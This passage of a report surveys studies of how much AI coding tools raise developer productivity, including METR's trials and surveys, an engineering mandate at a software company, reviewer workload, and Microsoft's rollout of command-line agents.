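| 10 who returned | Late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | Late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero. If large, mature projects were part of the reason for the first slowdown, the new recruits should have gained more than the returning developers, but their estimated gain is smaller. Chance could easily explain this, and so could the fact that METR was losing the people and tasks that AI helped most.

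A growing share of developers told METR that they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, even when METR paid them for tasks they had chosen themselves. Their refusal to take part is METR's main reason for distrusting the results, and it probably makes the time saving look smaller than it was.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take him twenty hours but that AI could finish in two. Withholding even a few such tasks can hide a real saving. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take four hours by hand. AI makes no difference to eight of them and cuts the other two to one hour each, so her total falls from 40 hours to 34, a saving of 15%. If she submits only the first eight, the trial will find no saving.

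Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one completed none of his no-AI tasks. If developers gave up on the tasks that were slowest by hand, the average time for no-AI tasks would be too low, and the measured saving would again be too small.

METR had meanwhile cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. It believes that developers refused or withheld tasks mainly because they now expected more from AI, but that lower pay probably contributed, since participants earned less for tedious work. The pay cut therefore probably lowered the estimate too.

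Some developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while an agent finished it. Counting the whole wait would make AI look slower than it was, while counting only the minutes spent giving instructions could leave out time lost switching between tasks and make AI look faster. A few developers also said that the quality of their finished code, or the amount of testing and documentation, differed depending on whether they had used AI, which makes comparing hours less fair.

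METR thinks its figures probably understate the saving, although the missing developers and tasks seem to be a minority, which limits the error. It also thinks AI likely sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

The breakdown also matters for companies, because a firm that wants to know how much time AI saves needs a group that works without it. METR depended on volunteers and could only offer them money, whereas an employer can require its staff to work without AI, as the Indian IT firm did in August 2026 when it removed everyone's AI tools before its trial. But as the tools improve, the firm gives up more output for every hour that its staff work without them.

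METR has considered several other designs, each with drawbacks. More people might accept the no-AI condition if trials were shorter and paid more. Assigning each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI would stop developers from picking which tasks to submit, but even more of them might refuse, and the trial would need more participants to detect the same effect.

### Asking about value instead of speed

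METR also returned to self-reported estimates, with more careful questions, in a survey of 349 technical workers from February to April 2026. It asked about speed and value separately. The questions about value included how many months respondents would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The median estimates were 3 times for speed and 1.4 to 2 times for value.

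METR had expected this gap, because people change what they work on when some tasks start to take less time. For the engineer who writes documents and pull requests, the gain in value was between 33% and 50%. To find out where, METR assumes that the value of her day is the square root of documents times pull requests, so that she needs some of both. Her old day, with four of each, is worth √16 = 4. Her new day, with four documents and eight pull requests, is worth √32, or about 5.7, which is 41% more. If AI makes pull requests five times as fast, her value rises by 124%, while the other two measures give 67% and 200%. In that case, an engineer who correctly says that today's work would have taken her three times as long without AI is only a little more than twice as valuable to her employer as before.

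METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for work that people do only because AI has made it easy, such as building an interactive dashboard that a research project hardly needs.

The gain in value is certain to fall between the other two measures only if people know how much AI helps with each task, and the first trial suggests they may not. A developer who shifts her time to tasks where AI only seems to help could produce less value than before. METR acknowledges that such mistakes could even make the measured gain smaller on new tasks than on old ones.

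The survey also has more ordinary weaknesses. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, while its own staff and their contacts were much more likely to respond. A quarter of the sample were software engineers, and more than a third were academics and doctoral students. The wording of the questions also affected the answers, since two of the questions about value should have produced equivalent answers but didn't.

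METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR leans towards the explanation that they knew about the first trial and corrected their estimates, but they may have overcorrected or may do different work. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It is confident that two of them, whose public results it could see, were exaggerating. It doubted two others and had too little information to judge another two. The seventh seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this increased the quantity of work more than its value.

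The respondents' memories of 2025 are another reason for caution. They put their gain in value at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected it to reach 2.5 times by March 2027. March 2025 fell in the middle of METR's first trial, whose participants believed they were saving 20% of their time, equivalent to working 1.25 times as fast, but were actually slower. The survey respondents were different people answering a different question, so they may have been right about themselves. But their figure for 2025 is close to the estimate that METR found to be wrong, and the survey provides no evidence that their figure for 2026 is more accurate.

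METR advises companies that run such surveys to ask about value, and to ask managers or staff who study productivity, rather than the engineers.

### Letting a model guess the time without AI

Another approach is to have an AI model estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. Amy Deng of METR tried this in February 2026 with 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions, which seven METR technical staff had produced in January. One model shortened the transcripts. A second, GPT-5, assessed which requests had succeeded and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the same results by hand. Deng told it to ignore failed attempts, abandoned work and time spent setting up agents. She then divided this estimate by the time the person had spent, counting every ten-minute period in which they typed at least one message.

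The results ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, depending on the person. Deng regards them as a soft upper limit on the real gain in productivity, for several reasons:

- The transcripts cover only work that people chose to give to Claude Code. Someone who works four times as fast for four hours and then sits in meetings for four hours gets 20 hours' worth of work done in eight, a gain of 2.5 times.
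- Some of the work would never have happened without AI. In one staff member's sample of eight pull requests, such work made up about 47% of the estimated time by hand.
- GPT-5 usually gave longer times than people did. It assumed an average experienced engineer, whereas METR's staff mostly do work they specialise in, and it could miss cases in which a session merely repeated an earlier failed one.

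Measuring working time by counting typed messages also introduces errors. A developer who spends half an hour silently reading an agent's code isn't counted as working, which inflates the estimated saving. But one short message counts as ten minutes of work, which reduces it.

Deng compared GPT-5's estimates with 34 human estimates and found that they were, on average, within a factor of two to three. That is close enough to distinguish a tenfold saving from none, but far too imprecise to distinguish a 20% saving from a 40% one. The human estimates were also guesses about how long work would take without AI, and the first trial gives reason to doubt such guesses.

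The person with the highest figure ran at least 2.3 main agents at once on average, while the others ran between 1.05 and 1.52. Deng suggests that trials in which developers do one task at a time may therefore miss part of what agents can do. But the extra tasks people give to parallel agents may be less valuable.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, adapted Deng's method to finished code. It studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. For each merged pull request, three models estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI, and Epoch AI used the middle estimate. It then added up the hours for each day a contributor made commits.

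| Quarter | Contributor-days | Work worth 12 hours or more | Work worth 24 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (from mid-April) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (to mid-June) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

By the second quarter of 2026, 8.2% of these days contained more work than anyone could do by hand in 24 hours, which long working days alone can't explain. The clear rise since late 2025 also suggests that AI was helping these engineers more than before.

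The level of the estimated hours is much less certain than the trend. The three models ranked pull requests by size very similarly, but for a typical one the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest, so work that one model puts at 24 hours could be less than ten according to another. Epoch AI also spreads the hours over the days on which commits appear, so if an engineer works on something for three days and commits it all on the third, all the work appears to have been done that day. Epoch AI treats the figures as an upper bound on time saved, because without AI these engineers would have built less, or built it differently.

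METR makes a similar objection to Tamkin and McCrory's (2025) estimate that the Claude chatbot could raise productivity across the whole economy by roughly 17%. That figure is based partly on model estimates that Claude cuts the time for a task by 80%. METR replies that the 80% saving may apply to the requests people send to Claude, such as translating one paragraph, but not to the rest of a translator's work.

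### Comparing one model with another

METR's newest work on the subject does not include a group working without AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on special access to one company, while its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), which appeared on 30 November, returned to random assignment. In the latter, Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud gave every participant eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that trains an AI model. They randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5.

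Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. That is a speed-up of 1.8 times, or a time saving of 45%, from a change of model alone. Nobody had to work without AI, so the design removes developers' main reason for refusing to take part. Everyone had the same task, so participants also couldn't hold back the tasks on which AI helps most.

A company could use the same method to decide whether a newer model is worth its price. It could not use the method to measure how much time AI saves in total, because Opus 4.6 was already speeding people up by an unknown amount. The pilot also covers only one task, and its result is unusually easy to check. Anyone can run the script and see immediately whether it has become faster, whereas a team that adds an invoice button has to wait for a colleague's review, and then for customers, to find out whether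 the work was good.

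## A software company that ordered its engineers to double their output

METR lost its control group because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. A company with records from before the tools arrived can instead compare each developer's current work with her earlier work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) does this at an unnamed software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to double their productivity within twelve months by adopting AI, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month.

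More and more employers issued such orders in 2025. The e-commerce company Shopify called effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt it. He and colleagues use "mandate" for anything from a stated expectation to an enforced rule. The mandate they studied had a date, a target and a named measure, so outsiders can check what happened.

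The company is young and mid-sized, sells software to other businesses and has several hundred people in research and development. It pays for AI coding tools without limiting how many people use them or how much, and it encourages staff to experiment. Much of its code is new. He and colleagues chose it because large gains should appear there if anywhere, and they treat their results as an upper bound rather than an industry average. The company supplied data but took no part in the analysis, and none of the researchers works there, which makes the study more independent than those at Microsoft and Google. Still, a company whose mandate had failed might have been less willing to share its data.

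The data run from January 2024 to April 2026 and cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, excluding those from automated accounts. Logs from the two main tools, Cursor and Claude Code, record who used AI each month and how many lines it wrote for them. The company also labels pull requests that it attributes to AI, and their share rose from almost nothing before the mandate to about 90% by the end. For their main estimates, the researchers kept the 564 developers who were active in at least three months. Of these, 451 started using AI at some point and 113 have no recorded use.

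### Comparing developers with their own past

Selection bias was severe because early adopters were already more productive before they adopted, by more than 1.9 standard deviations. Comparing developers with their own past output avoids this problem, but output also changes for reasons unrelated to AI, such as holidays or a product launch. The researchers therefore also need to compare them with colleagues to measure those changes.

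Suppose a developer submits 20 pull requests a month before she starts using AI in August and 30 a month afterwards. Over the same period, a colleague who never uses AI goes from 20 to 24. The method, which economists call difference-in-differences, assumes that her output would also have risen by 20% without AI, to 24. The estimated effect of AI is therefore 30/24, or 1.25 times, instead of the 1.5 times in her raw numbers.

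The mandate reached everyone on the same day, so nothing in the data can separate its effect from other changes at the company in June 2025. Adoption is easier to study because developers started in different months. If output tends to rise when each developer starts, whichever month that is, a company-wide event is an unlikely explanation. The preferred model of He and colleagues makes all these comparisons at once:

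$$\log(y_{it}) = \alpha_i + \gamma_t + \beta \cdot \text{Adopted}_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here *y* is the number of pull requests that developer *i* submits in month *t*, α is her usual level, γ is the effect of anything that changed for everyone that month, and ε is the unexplained remainder. "Adopted" is 1 in months when she uses AI and 0 otherwise. In the model, using AI multiplies her output by e^β, so the estimated β of 0.201 means 1.22 times as many pull requests.

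The result measures the effect of AI only if adopters' output would otherwise have changed in the same way as their colleagues' output. Adopters' output showed no significant trend relative to their colleagues' in the months before they started using AI, which gives some support for this assumption. That check would miss a developer who starts using AI in the same month she joins a project with many small, easy changes.

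Another problem is that the model estimates the common trend from everyone whose AI use did not change in a given period, including people who adopted AI earlier. If AI is still raising their output, the estimated trend includes part of its effect. In the example, if the colleague had started using AI in the spring, his rise from 20 to 24 might itself be due to AI, and subtracting it would then understate the developer's gain. Stricter methods therefore exclude earlier adopters from the comparison group.

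### From 2.09 times to no clear effect

The answer depends heavily on which of these comparisons the researchers make. The table also converts each figure into time saved per pull request, on the assumption that working hours and the work behind each pull request stayed the same.

| Calculation | Output multiplied by | Time saved per pull request | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw average, April 2026 against January–April 2025 | 2.09 | 52% | AI caused the whole rise |
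| Baseline model, adoption and accumulated use | 1.72 | 42% | Everything else that changed did so in one step in June 2025 |
| Preferred model, adoption and accumulated use | 1.46 | 32% | Heavier use causes higher output, and nothing shared by everyone counts |
| Preferred model, adoption only | 1.22 | 18% | Earlier adopters are a fair comparison group |
| Callaway–Sant'Anna method, adoption only | 1.18 (not significant) | 15% | Adopters would have followed the trend of those who had not yet adopted |
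| Borusyak method, adoption only | 1.14 (borderline) | 12% | Months without AI use predict what adopters would have done |

The raw figure is the rise in monthly pull requests per active developer, from 21.2 to 44.3. Merged pull requests per engineer, the mandate's measure, rose by a factor of 2.31 when the researchers included months in which people submitted nothing, so the company met its target. New hires do not explain the rise, because the 246 developers who were active throughout increased their output by a factor of 2.3. However, the endpoint is a single month, the last in the data, so nobody outside the company knows whether output stayed at that level.

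In the baseline model, the gain has three parts, measured in logarithms so that they add up: 0.14 from starting to use AI, 0.45 from accumulated use and −0.05 from the mandate itself. The total is 0.54, which means output rose by a factor of 1.72 (e^0.54). The model allows for only one company-wide change, in June 2025, so anything else that gradually raised output over the following months looks like an effect of accumulated AI use, which was growing at the same time.

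The preferred model removes this weakness by allowing every month to differ. The starting effect falls to 0.11 and the effect of accumulated use to about 0.27, which together give 1.46 times the throughput. But this model leaves out any benefit that reached all developers in the same month, such as from automated reviewers or better AI models that everyone used. He and colleagues therefore estimate that AI multiplied the company's throughput by between about 1.5, if none of the shared rise came from AI, and 2.09, if all of it did.

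The lower end of that range is less certain than it looks, because developers decide for themselves how much to use AI, and those who ship more code also accumulate more AI-written lines. The researchers count only lines from earlier months, so a month's output cannot inflate the measure of AI use for that same month. But a developer whose productivity is rising for other reasons will still tend to have more past use and more current output. The researchers accept that this part of the estimate is an association.

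The stricter methods, Callaway–Sant'Anna and Borusyak, give lower figures for adoption because they subtract the rise in non-users' output from the adopters' gain. By early 2026 almost everyone had started using AI, so only a small group of non-users was left to measure that rise. Subtracting it is correct if the cause was something like an easier set of projects, but wrong if the supposed non-users were also benefiting from AI. Some of them were, since 36 of the 113 developers with no recorded use had submitted at least one pull request with the AI label. When the researchers count that label as adoption too, the baseline estimate for adoption alone rises from 1.42 to 1.51 times.

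The adoption-only figures also average over every month since a developer started using AI, whereas the 1.46 describes developers at the level of use they had reached by April 2026, so the two should differ if the benefit grows with use. Together, the estimates suggest that AI raised an individual developer's output by between one-seventh and one-half, plus an unknown share of the company-wide increase. Even the upper figure is far below the doubling that the company could report from the same data, although it exceeds the roughly 40% that researchers found among Microsoft engineers in their heaviest weeks of use.

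### Ten months to a doubling

Throughput hardly changed when the mandate began, so an evaluation after one quarter would have found little improvement. In the baseline model, throughput rises by about 10% in the months after June 2025 beyond what adoption explains. Average throughput had doubled by April 2026, ten months into the twelve-month period. Much of the increase came in early 2026, when output rose for both users and non-users.

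The evidence is less clear on how the gain changes after a developer starts using AI. In a simple analysis of adopters only, the gain reaches 1.99 times after nine months. With separate adjustments for each month, it is 1.27 times after one month, 1.32 after three, 1.27 after six and 1.40 after nine. The Borusyak method gives between 1.14 and 1.22 times at the same points, with no steady increase. So the nearly twofold gain at nine months mostly reflects changes that affected the whole company.

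He and colleagues found that the number of AI-written lines a developer had accumulated predicted output better than months since adoption did. Their preferred model uses the logarithm of that number, with a coefficient of 0.025, so doubling a developer's accumulated lines goes with about 1.7% more pull requests. On this curve, the first 1,000 lines add about 0.17 to the logarithm of output, while going from 1,000 to 50,000 adds only about 0.10, so most of the gain would come early. The curve's shape is uncertain, though, because a square root fits slightly better than a logarithm and implies a total gain of 1.59 times, while a straight line implies 1.40 times.

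The improvement over time may have come from developers' practice or from better models. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 between September 2025 and February 2026, and the AI-labelled share of pull requests rose fastest after Opus 4.5. The researchers tested whether AI users pulled ahead of non-users after each release. None of the changes was statistically significant, and when the researchers tested a made-up release in August 2025, they found an effect of the same order as the one for Sonnet 4.5. By the time Opus 4.6 came out, hardly any non-users were left for comparison. A manager can't tell from these data whether to spend money on training or on the newest model.

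The age of the code made a clearer difference. In the baseline model, adoption raised output by 44% in repositories (separate collections of code) that the company had started in 2022 or later. In older repositories, the estimated increase was 12% and not statistically significant, but the difference between the two estimates was significant. This difference fits the slowdown that METR measured on large, mature projects, and it means that a bank or insurer with decades of old software should expect a smaller gain than this company got.

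Seniority mattered less. The estimated gain was 27% for individual contributors (the lowest engineering grade), 42% for senior engineers, 39% for staff engineers and 38% for principal engineers, of whom there were only 16. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance. Junior developers seemed to gain more in Microsoft's Copilot trial, but that difference was also uncertain. Managers at the mandate company had the largest increase, at 86%, but they had written little code before, so a few extra pull requests make a large percentage increase.

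### Whether engineers gamed the target

The mandate made pull requests a target, which gave engineers a reason to produce more of them even if they got no more work done. Goodhart's law is the general principle that a metric stops being a good measure once people are rewarded for raising it.

Amazon ran into this problem in 2026. An internal leaderboard called Kirorank scored staff on their activity on the company's AI development platform, and some gave agents unnecessary tasks to climb the ranking, according to Tilo (2026), in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*. Amazon had to pay for the computing, and it shut the leaderboard down. It still wants more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week.

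In October, Amazon's senior engineers addressed the issue in a memo, which Terkowitz (2026) published in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. They call counts of AI use and code changes "deeply flawed" and warn that turning them into targets could increase costs and complexity. They also say that the counts correlate well with the results that matter, but the same correlation would appear if the most productive teams had taken up AI first, as the most productive developers did at the mandate company. More usefully, they advise managers to check whether the heaviest users also deliver more, as Tilo reports.

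The number of pull requests is harder to inflate than AI use, but developers can still raise it by splitting one request into several. He and colleagues ran four checks for this and other ways of meeting the target without doing more useful work.

The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%, while the number of files in each stayed about the same. If developers had only split the same work into more pull requests, each should have become smaller, so splitting can't be the only explanation. But AI also tends to write longer code for the same feature. A developer whose invoice button now takes 120 lines instead of 60 could split it into two pull requests that are each as long as the old one. The evidence is also weaker with month-by-month adjustments, which show adoption raising pull requests by about 15% but total lines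 by only 6%, an increase that chance could explain.

Routine chores, such as updating the outside code that the software uses, did not crowd out other work as engineers tried to meet their quota. The researchers sorted pull requests by title and branch name. They estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, developers submitted 2.1 times as many new features, 2.6 times as many bug fixes and 1.9 times as much maintenance as they would have without AI. But the researchers couldn't classify a third of the pull requests by title, and AI tools write more regular titles than people do, which could make some categories appear to grow. The rise in bug fixes is also ambiguous, because developers may have been fixing old faults or new ones.

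Developers could have produced more by working longer hours, without saving any time. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average developer's active days rose from 14.1 to 15.2 a month, while pull requests per active day rose from 1.4 to 2.5. The extra days account for at most about a fifth of the increase in pull requests. The share of activity outside a developer's normal hours also rose, from 7% to 11%. The researchers inferred working time from when people submitted, saved or reviewed code, so they may have missed evenings spent reading an agent's output.

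The last check was for hasty work that needed repair. In the week after an AI-labelled pull request, the same author was about 5 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix to the same repository, but also about 5 points more likely to submit a new feature. Engineers therefore seem to have been busier in general, not just with fixing mistakes. The check misses faults that a colleague repaired or that surfaced more than two weeks later.

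These results make crude gaming unlikely. The design also gives some protection, because developers who did not use AI were under the same mandate. If everyone had started splitting pull requests in the same month, the preferred model would have subtracted the increase, but the 2.09 would still include it. The company did not share its issue tracker, so He and colleagues could not count how many customer requests the engineers had dealt with.

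### Twice the load on each reviewer

The company's total number of pull requests rose by a factor of 3.1, because the staff grew and each developer produced more of them. The number of people who reviewed code rose only by a factor of 1.5, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The company adjusted mostly through automation. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewer checked rose from about 19% to about 84%.

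Human reviewers left a written comment on about 39% of pull requests at first and about 21% by the end. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. If the invoice button arrived in April 2026, it had about a one in five chance of getting a comment from a colleague and a one in three chance of being merged without anyone looking at it.

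After the mandate, changes labelled as AI work also took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging than other pull requests of the same size by the same author in the same month. They drew about 9% more comments but did not go through more rounds of correction. Changes were not labelled at random, so the AI-labelled ones may have been more complicated in ways that size does not capture.

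Across the company, the slowest tenth of pull requests took at least 66 hours from first commit to merging at the peak in 2025. The delay then shrank, but careful review had not become much faster. Among pull requests that a person commented on, the slowest tenth still took at least about 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the volume grew. The company reduced its average delay by sending fewer changes through careful review, and late in the period it began to let AI approve some of them. At firms that hold changes back for a scheduled release, a review queue like this can delay the whole release.

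Reviewers elsewhere report similar strain. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590 more in July and August 2026. Interviewees described more and larger pull requests from authors who took too little responsibility for them. In the survey, developers who used AI for reviewing had no less difficulty keeping up than those who didn't. This is evidence against the idea that a company can remove the bottleneck just by adding an automated reviewer, though AI reviewers may still be useful, since the people with the heaviest load may be the most likely to try them.

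Some of the change may be welcome. In the same survey, 71% of respondents said their reviews had shifted towards larger questions such as design and purpose, and interviewees said AI had removed minor faults. But 50% said review had become less useful for learning new ways to code, while 28% disagreed. Newman and colleagues recommend that engineers have AI review their code and then correct it before asking a colleague to review it. This moves work back to the person who wrote the code, so a company that counts only reviewers' hours would overstate the time it saves.

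### What the flat revert rate can reveal

A revert is a pull request that undoes an earlier change, usually because the change caused a problem. The estimated number of reverts per developer rose 1.4 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, and their share of the total fell slightly. If thinner review had let through many serious faults, reverts should have risen faster than other pull requests. The share of pull requests that were eventually merged stayed about the same.

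This is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and He and colleagues interpret it that way too. It is weak evidence about subtler changes. A developer who finds a fault can repair it in a new pull request instead of undoing the old one, and coding agents make such repairs easier, so reverts may now account for a smaller share of faults. The faster growth in bug fixes would fit this explanation. Neither reverts nor merges show how often the software failed for customers or whether the code has become harder to change. Borg and colleagues' experiment found no large maintenance penalty, but it tested small tasks and earlier tools. Most of the company's AI-written code was also less than a year old when the data ended.

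### AI spending per pull request

The company's spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per active developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, about twenty times as much. Dividing the April figure by 44.3 pull requests gives about $19 per pull request. Dividing the July figure by the 21.2 pull requests that developers averaged before the mandate gives about $2. These are minimum costs because they leave out Cursor, the automated reviewers and the agents the company built itself.

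The cost of each additional pull request is higher and depends on how many AI produced. If AI caused the whole increase from 21.2 to 44.3, the company paid $856 for 23.1 extra pull requests, or about $37 each. If AI multiplied pull requests by 1.46, developers would have submitted about 30.3 without it, and the 14 extra ones cost about $61 each. If it multiplied them by 1.14, the lowest estimate, there were only 5.4 extra ones, at about $157 each. The $157 figure is probably too high, because it combines an average effect over many months with the spending of the most expensive month.

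These sums are still small next to the cost of a programmer. At the $150 an hour that METR paid the developers in its first trial, $856 buys 5.7 hours of work, or less than 4% of a 160-hour month. If Claude Code actually saved more time than that, it would cover its cost, provided that extra reviewing did not use up the time saved writing code.

Further spending is less certain to bring a similar return. On the preferred model's logarithmic curve, a developer who doubled her accumulated AI-written lines from the April 2026 level would submit less than one additional pull request a month.

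## Microsoft's 2026 rollout of command-line coding agents

By early 2026, almost every developer at the company with the doubling mandate was using AI, which left few non-users for comparison, but Microsoft still had many engineers who had never tried the newest tools. In July 2026, Murphy-Hill and colleagues reported what happened when Microsoft offered tens of thousands of engineers two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. Both run in the command line, a text window where developers type instructions to the computer.

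These engineers had already had GitHub Copilot in their editors for several years, first as autocomplete and later with chat and an agent. Those who didn't adopt the new command-line agents could keep using Copilot, so the study measures what the new agents added to the older tools. The gain over working without AI is probably larger, since Microsoft's earlier trial suggests that Copilot alone raised output.

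### Predicting output without the agents

The first estimate covers engineers who used either agent between 5 and 11 January 2026, when use at Microsoft began to rise rapidly. These engineers chose to try an agent, so they may differ from their colleagues. Murphy-Hill and colleagues therefore compared them with engineers who never used either agent, whom they randomly split into ten groups. They calculated each group's average number of merged pull requests per engineer each day. Using a statistical method called CausalImpact, they modelled how the adopters' average moved with the ten groups' averages over the 461 days before the rollout. They then used the groups' averages over the next 115 days to predict what the adopters would have merged without the agents.

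Suppose the adopters had always merged 1.2 times as many pull requests as the comparison groups. If the comparison groups averaged 0.50 a day after the rollout, the method would predict 0.60 for the adopters. If the adopters actually merged 0.744, the estimated gain would be 24%.

The estimated increase in pull requests was 24.0%, with a 95% interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. If working hours and the work behind each pull request stayed the same, each one would have taken about 19% less time. If that work filled 30% of the week, the whole week's work would have taken about 6% less time. The estimate applies only to people who code regularly, because the study excluded anyone who had merged fewer than two pull requests in a four-week period before the rollout.

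Holidays, company-wide deadlines and any general rise in pull requests affect the comparison groups too, so they don't distort the result. An event that affects only the adopters would. For example, if many of them were working on a product due in March, the estimated effect of the agents would include the extra work before the deadline. Murphy-Hill and colleagues checked for such problems by estimating the effect of a false rollout date, 6 October 2025. The estimate was −1.1%, with an interval from −10.6% to 8.6%. Adopters' output was therefore not clearly growing faster than their colleagues' before they had the agents, but the test can't detect a change that began in January.

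The rollout may also have affected the comparison groups. Some of their members presumably had to review the adopters' extra pull requests. If this left them less time for their own code, the prediction was too low and the estimated gain too high.

The estimated gain was 29.4% in February (interval 18% to 44%) and 20.0% in March and April (7% to 36%). The intervals overlap widely, so chance could easily explain the drop, but the figures also fit a real decline of about a third.

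### The problem of busy weeks

Murphy-Hill and colleagues also compared weeks when an engineer used an agent with weeks when the same engineer didn't. Engineers merged 15.0% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days, and 50.1% more when they used it on five or more. As in the study of the doubling mandate, neither differences in skill between engineers nor company-wide events can produce this pattern.

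Busy weeks could produce this result, however. An engineer who spends three days of the week on a training course can use an agent on only two working days, and she will also merge less code. When she has a deadline, she may code and use the agent every day, and merge more than usual. The number of days she uses an agent therefore partly reflects how many days she codes, and the model does not adjust for her working hours. Murphy-Hill and colleagues treat the result as an association and point to another Microsoft study that did adjust for working time.

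### Holding coding time constant

*GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) followed 16,223 engineers in Microsoft's Cloud+AI organisation for 43 weeks, from February to December 2025. The study covered Copilot in code editors, so its results are only indirect evidence about command-line agents. Microsoft's records showed how long each engineer actively used an editor and a web browser each week. The researchers excluded weeks with less than ten hours of computer activity, which were probably holidays or other leave.

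The simplest way to adjust for busy weeks would be to count pull requests per hour of coding. That assumes that twice the hours produce twice the pull requests, and in these data output rose more slowly than that. Heilman and colleagues instead estimated the relationship from the data:

$$\log E[\text{PRs}_{it}] = \alpha_i + \delta_t + 0.021\,C_{it} + 0.031\,B_{it} + \beta_{\text{use}}$$

Here *C* and *B* are engineer *i*'s hours of coding and browsing in week *t*, α is her usual level, δ is the effect of anything that changed for everyone that week, and β depends on how much she used Copilot. Suppose she completes two pull requests in an ordinary week without Copilot. If she codes ten hours more than that, still without Copilot, the model predicts 2 × e^0.21, or about 2.5 pull requests, so only output above 2.5 counts as a gain from the tool. For the heaviest use, β is 0.340, which raises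 the prediction to about 3.5.

The researchers measured use by counting Copilot's suggestions, the engineer's prompts and the suggestions she accepted. The table compares weeks at each level of use with weeks of no use, which made up 32.5% of the total.

| Copilot interactions in the week | Share of weeks | All pull requests | Those changing seven or more files | Those not limited to settings and documentation |
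|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–41 | 22.6% | +21.0% | +11% | +21% |
| 42–164 | 22.5% | +39.4% | +47% | +51% |
| 165 or more | 22.4% | +40.5% | +70% | +58% |

The last two columns are evidence that engineers didn't just split their work into smaller pieces or do easier paperwork in weeks of heavy use. The 70% may still be too high, because if AI-written changes tend to touch more files, some pull requests that would once have counted as medium-sized now count as large.

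The researchers also checked whether engineers use more AI of every kind in productive weeks. Use of Copilot in Word, Excel, Teams and similar programs was associated with a difference of at most about 3% in pull requests. In weeks when an engineer used the agents heavily, teammates' output rose by only 1% to 2%, so pressure on the whole team probably doesn't explain the engineer's own gain. Engineers also reviewed more of their colleagues' code in those weeks, so they were not gaining time by putting off reviews.

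The checks do not account for changes in the kind of work a developer does from week to week, which is a serious problem. Copilot makes suggestions as a developer types, so she interacts with it more when she is writing a lot of new code. A week spent hunting for an obscure fault might take 20 hours in the editor, with few suggestions and one pull request at the end. Building the invoice button and similar features might take the same 20 hours but involve hundreds of suggestions and four pull requests. Holding coding time constant therefore does not separate the effect of Copilot from the effect of the kind of work. Heilman and colleagues acknowledge that easier tasks or bursts of motivation could still explain part of the result.

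The size of the effect is another reason for caution. In the study's model, heavy use of Copilot has the same effect as 16 extra hours of coding (0.340/0.021), which seems like a lot for the tools of 2025. Time in the editor may be a poor measure of effort, in which case adjusting for it removes only part of the busy-week problem.

Heilman and colleagues argue that their estimate could also be too low. If Copilot lets an engineer finish early and she spends the saved time on something other than code, part of the benefit is shorter coding time. The model holds coding time constant, so the estimate leaves that part out. Nobody knows whether this bias outweighs the one in the other direction.

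When the researchers measured use in days instead of interactions, the gain in the heaviest weeks rose from 40.5% to 54%. They describe days of use as largely a proxy for days spent coding. The 50.1% figure for command-line agents is also based on days of use, with no adjustment for hours, so it is probably too high. The 24.0% figure is a better guide for a company because it averages over all the adopters' weeks, including weeks when they barely used an agent.

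Microsoft itself quotes the 40% figure in its introduction to EngThrive, but as a measure of activity, not of results.

### Who tries an agent and who gains most

Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied adoption only for Copilot CLI, which every engineer in that part of the study could have tried from the start. The best predictor of adoption was whether an engineer's colleagues, defined as those who report to the same manager's manager, were using the tool. When more than a quarter of them had recently used it, an engineer's odds of trying it in a given week were 216% higher than when none had. If the chance was 5% when none had, it would be about 14% in the higher-use group. Engineers whose manager used the tool had 82% higher odds of trying it. People may have copied their colleagues, but similar people also tend to work together, and the researchers couldn't separate these explanations with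 their data.

This clustering could bias the 24% estimate. If whole teams adopted together, anything else that happened to those teams in early 2026 would also have affected many adopters at once, and the comparison groups would not reflect it.

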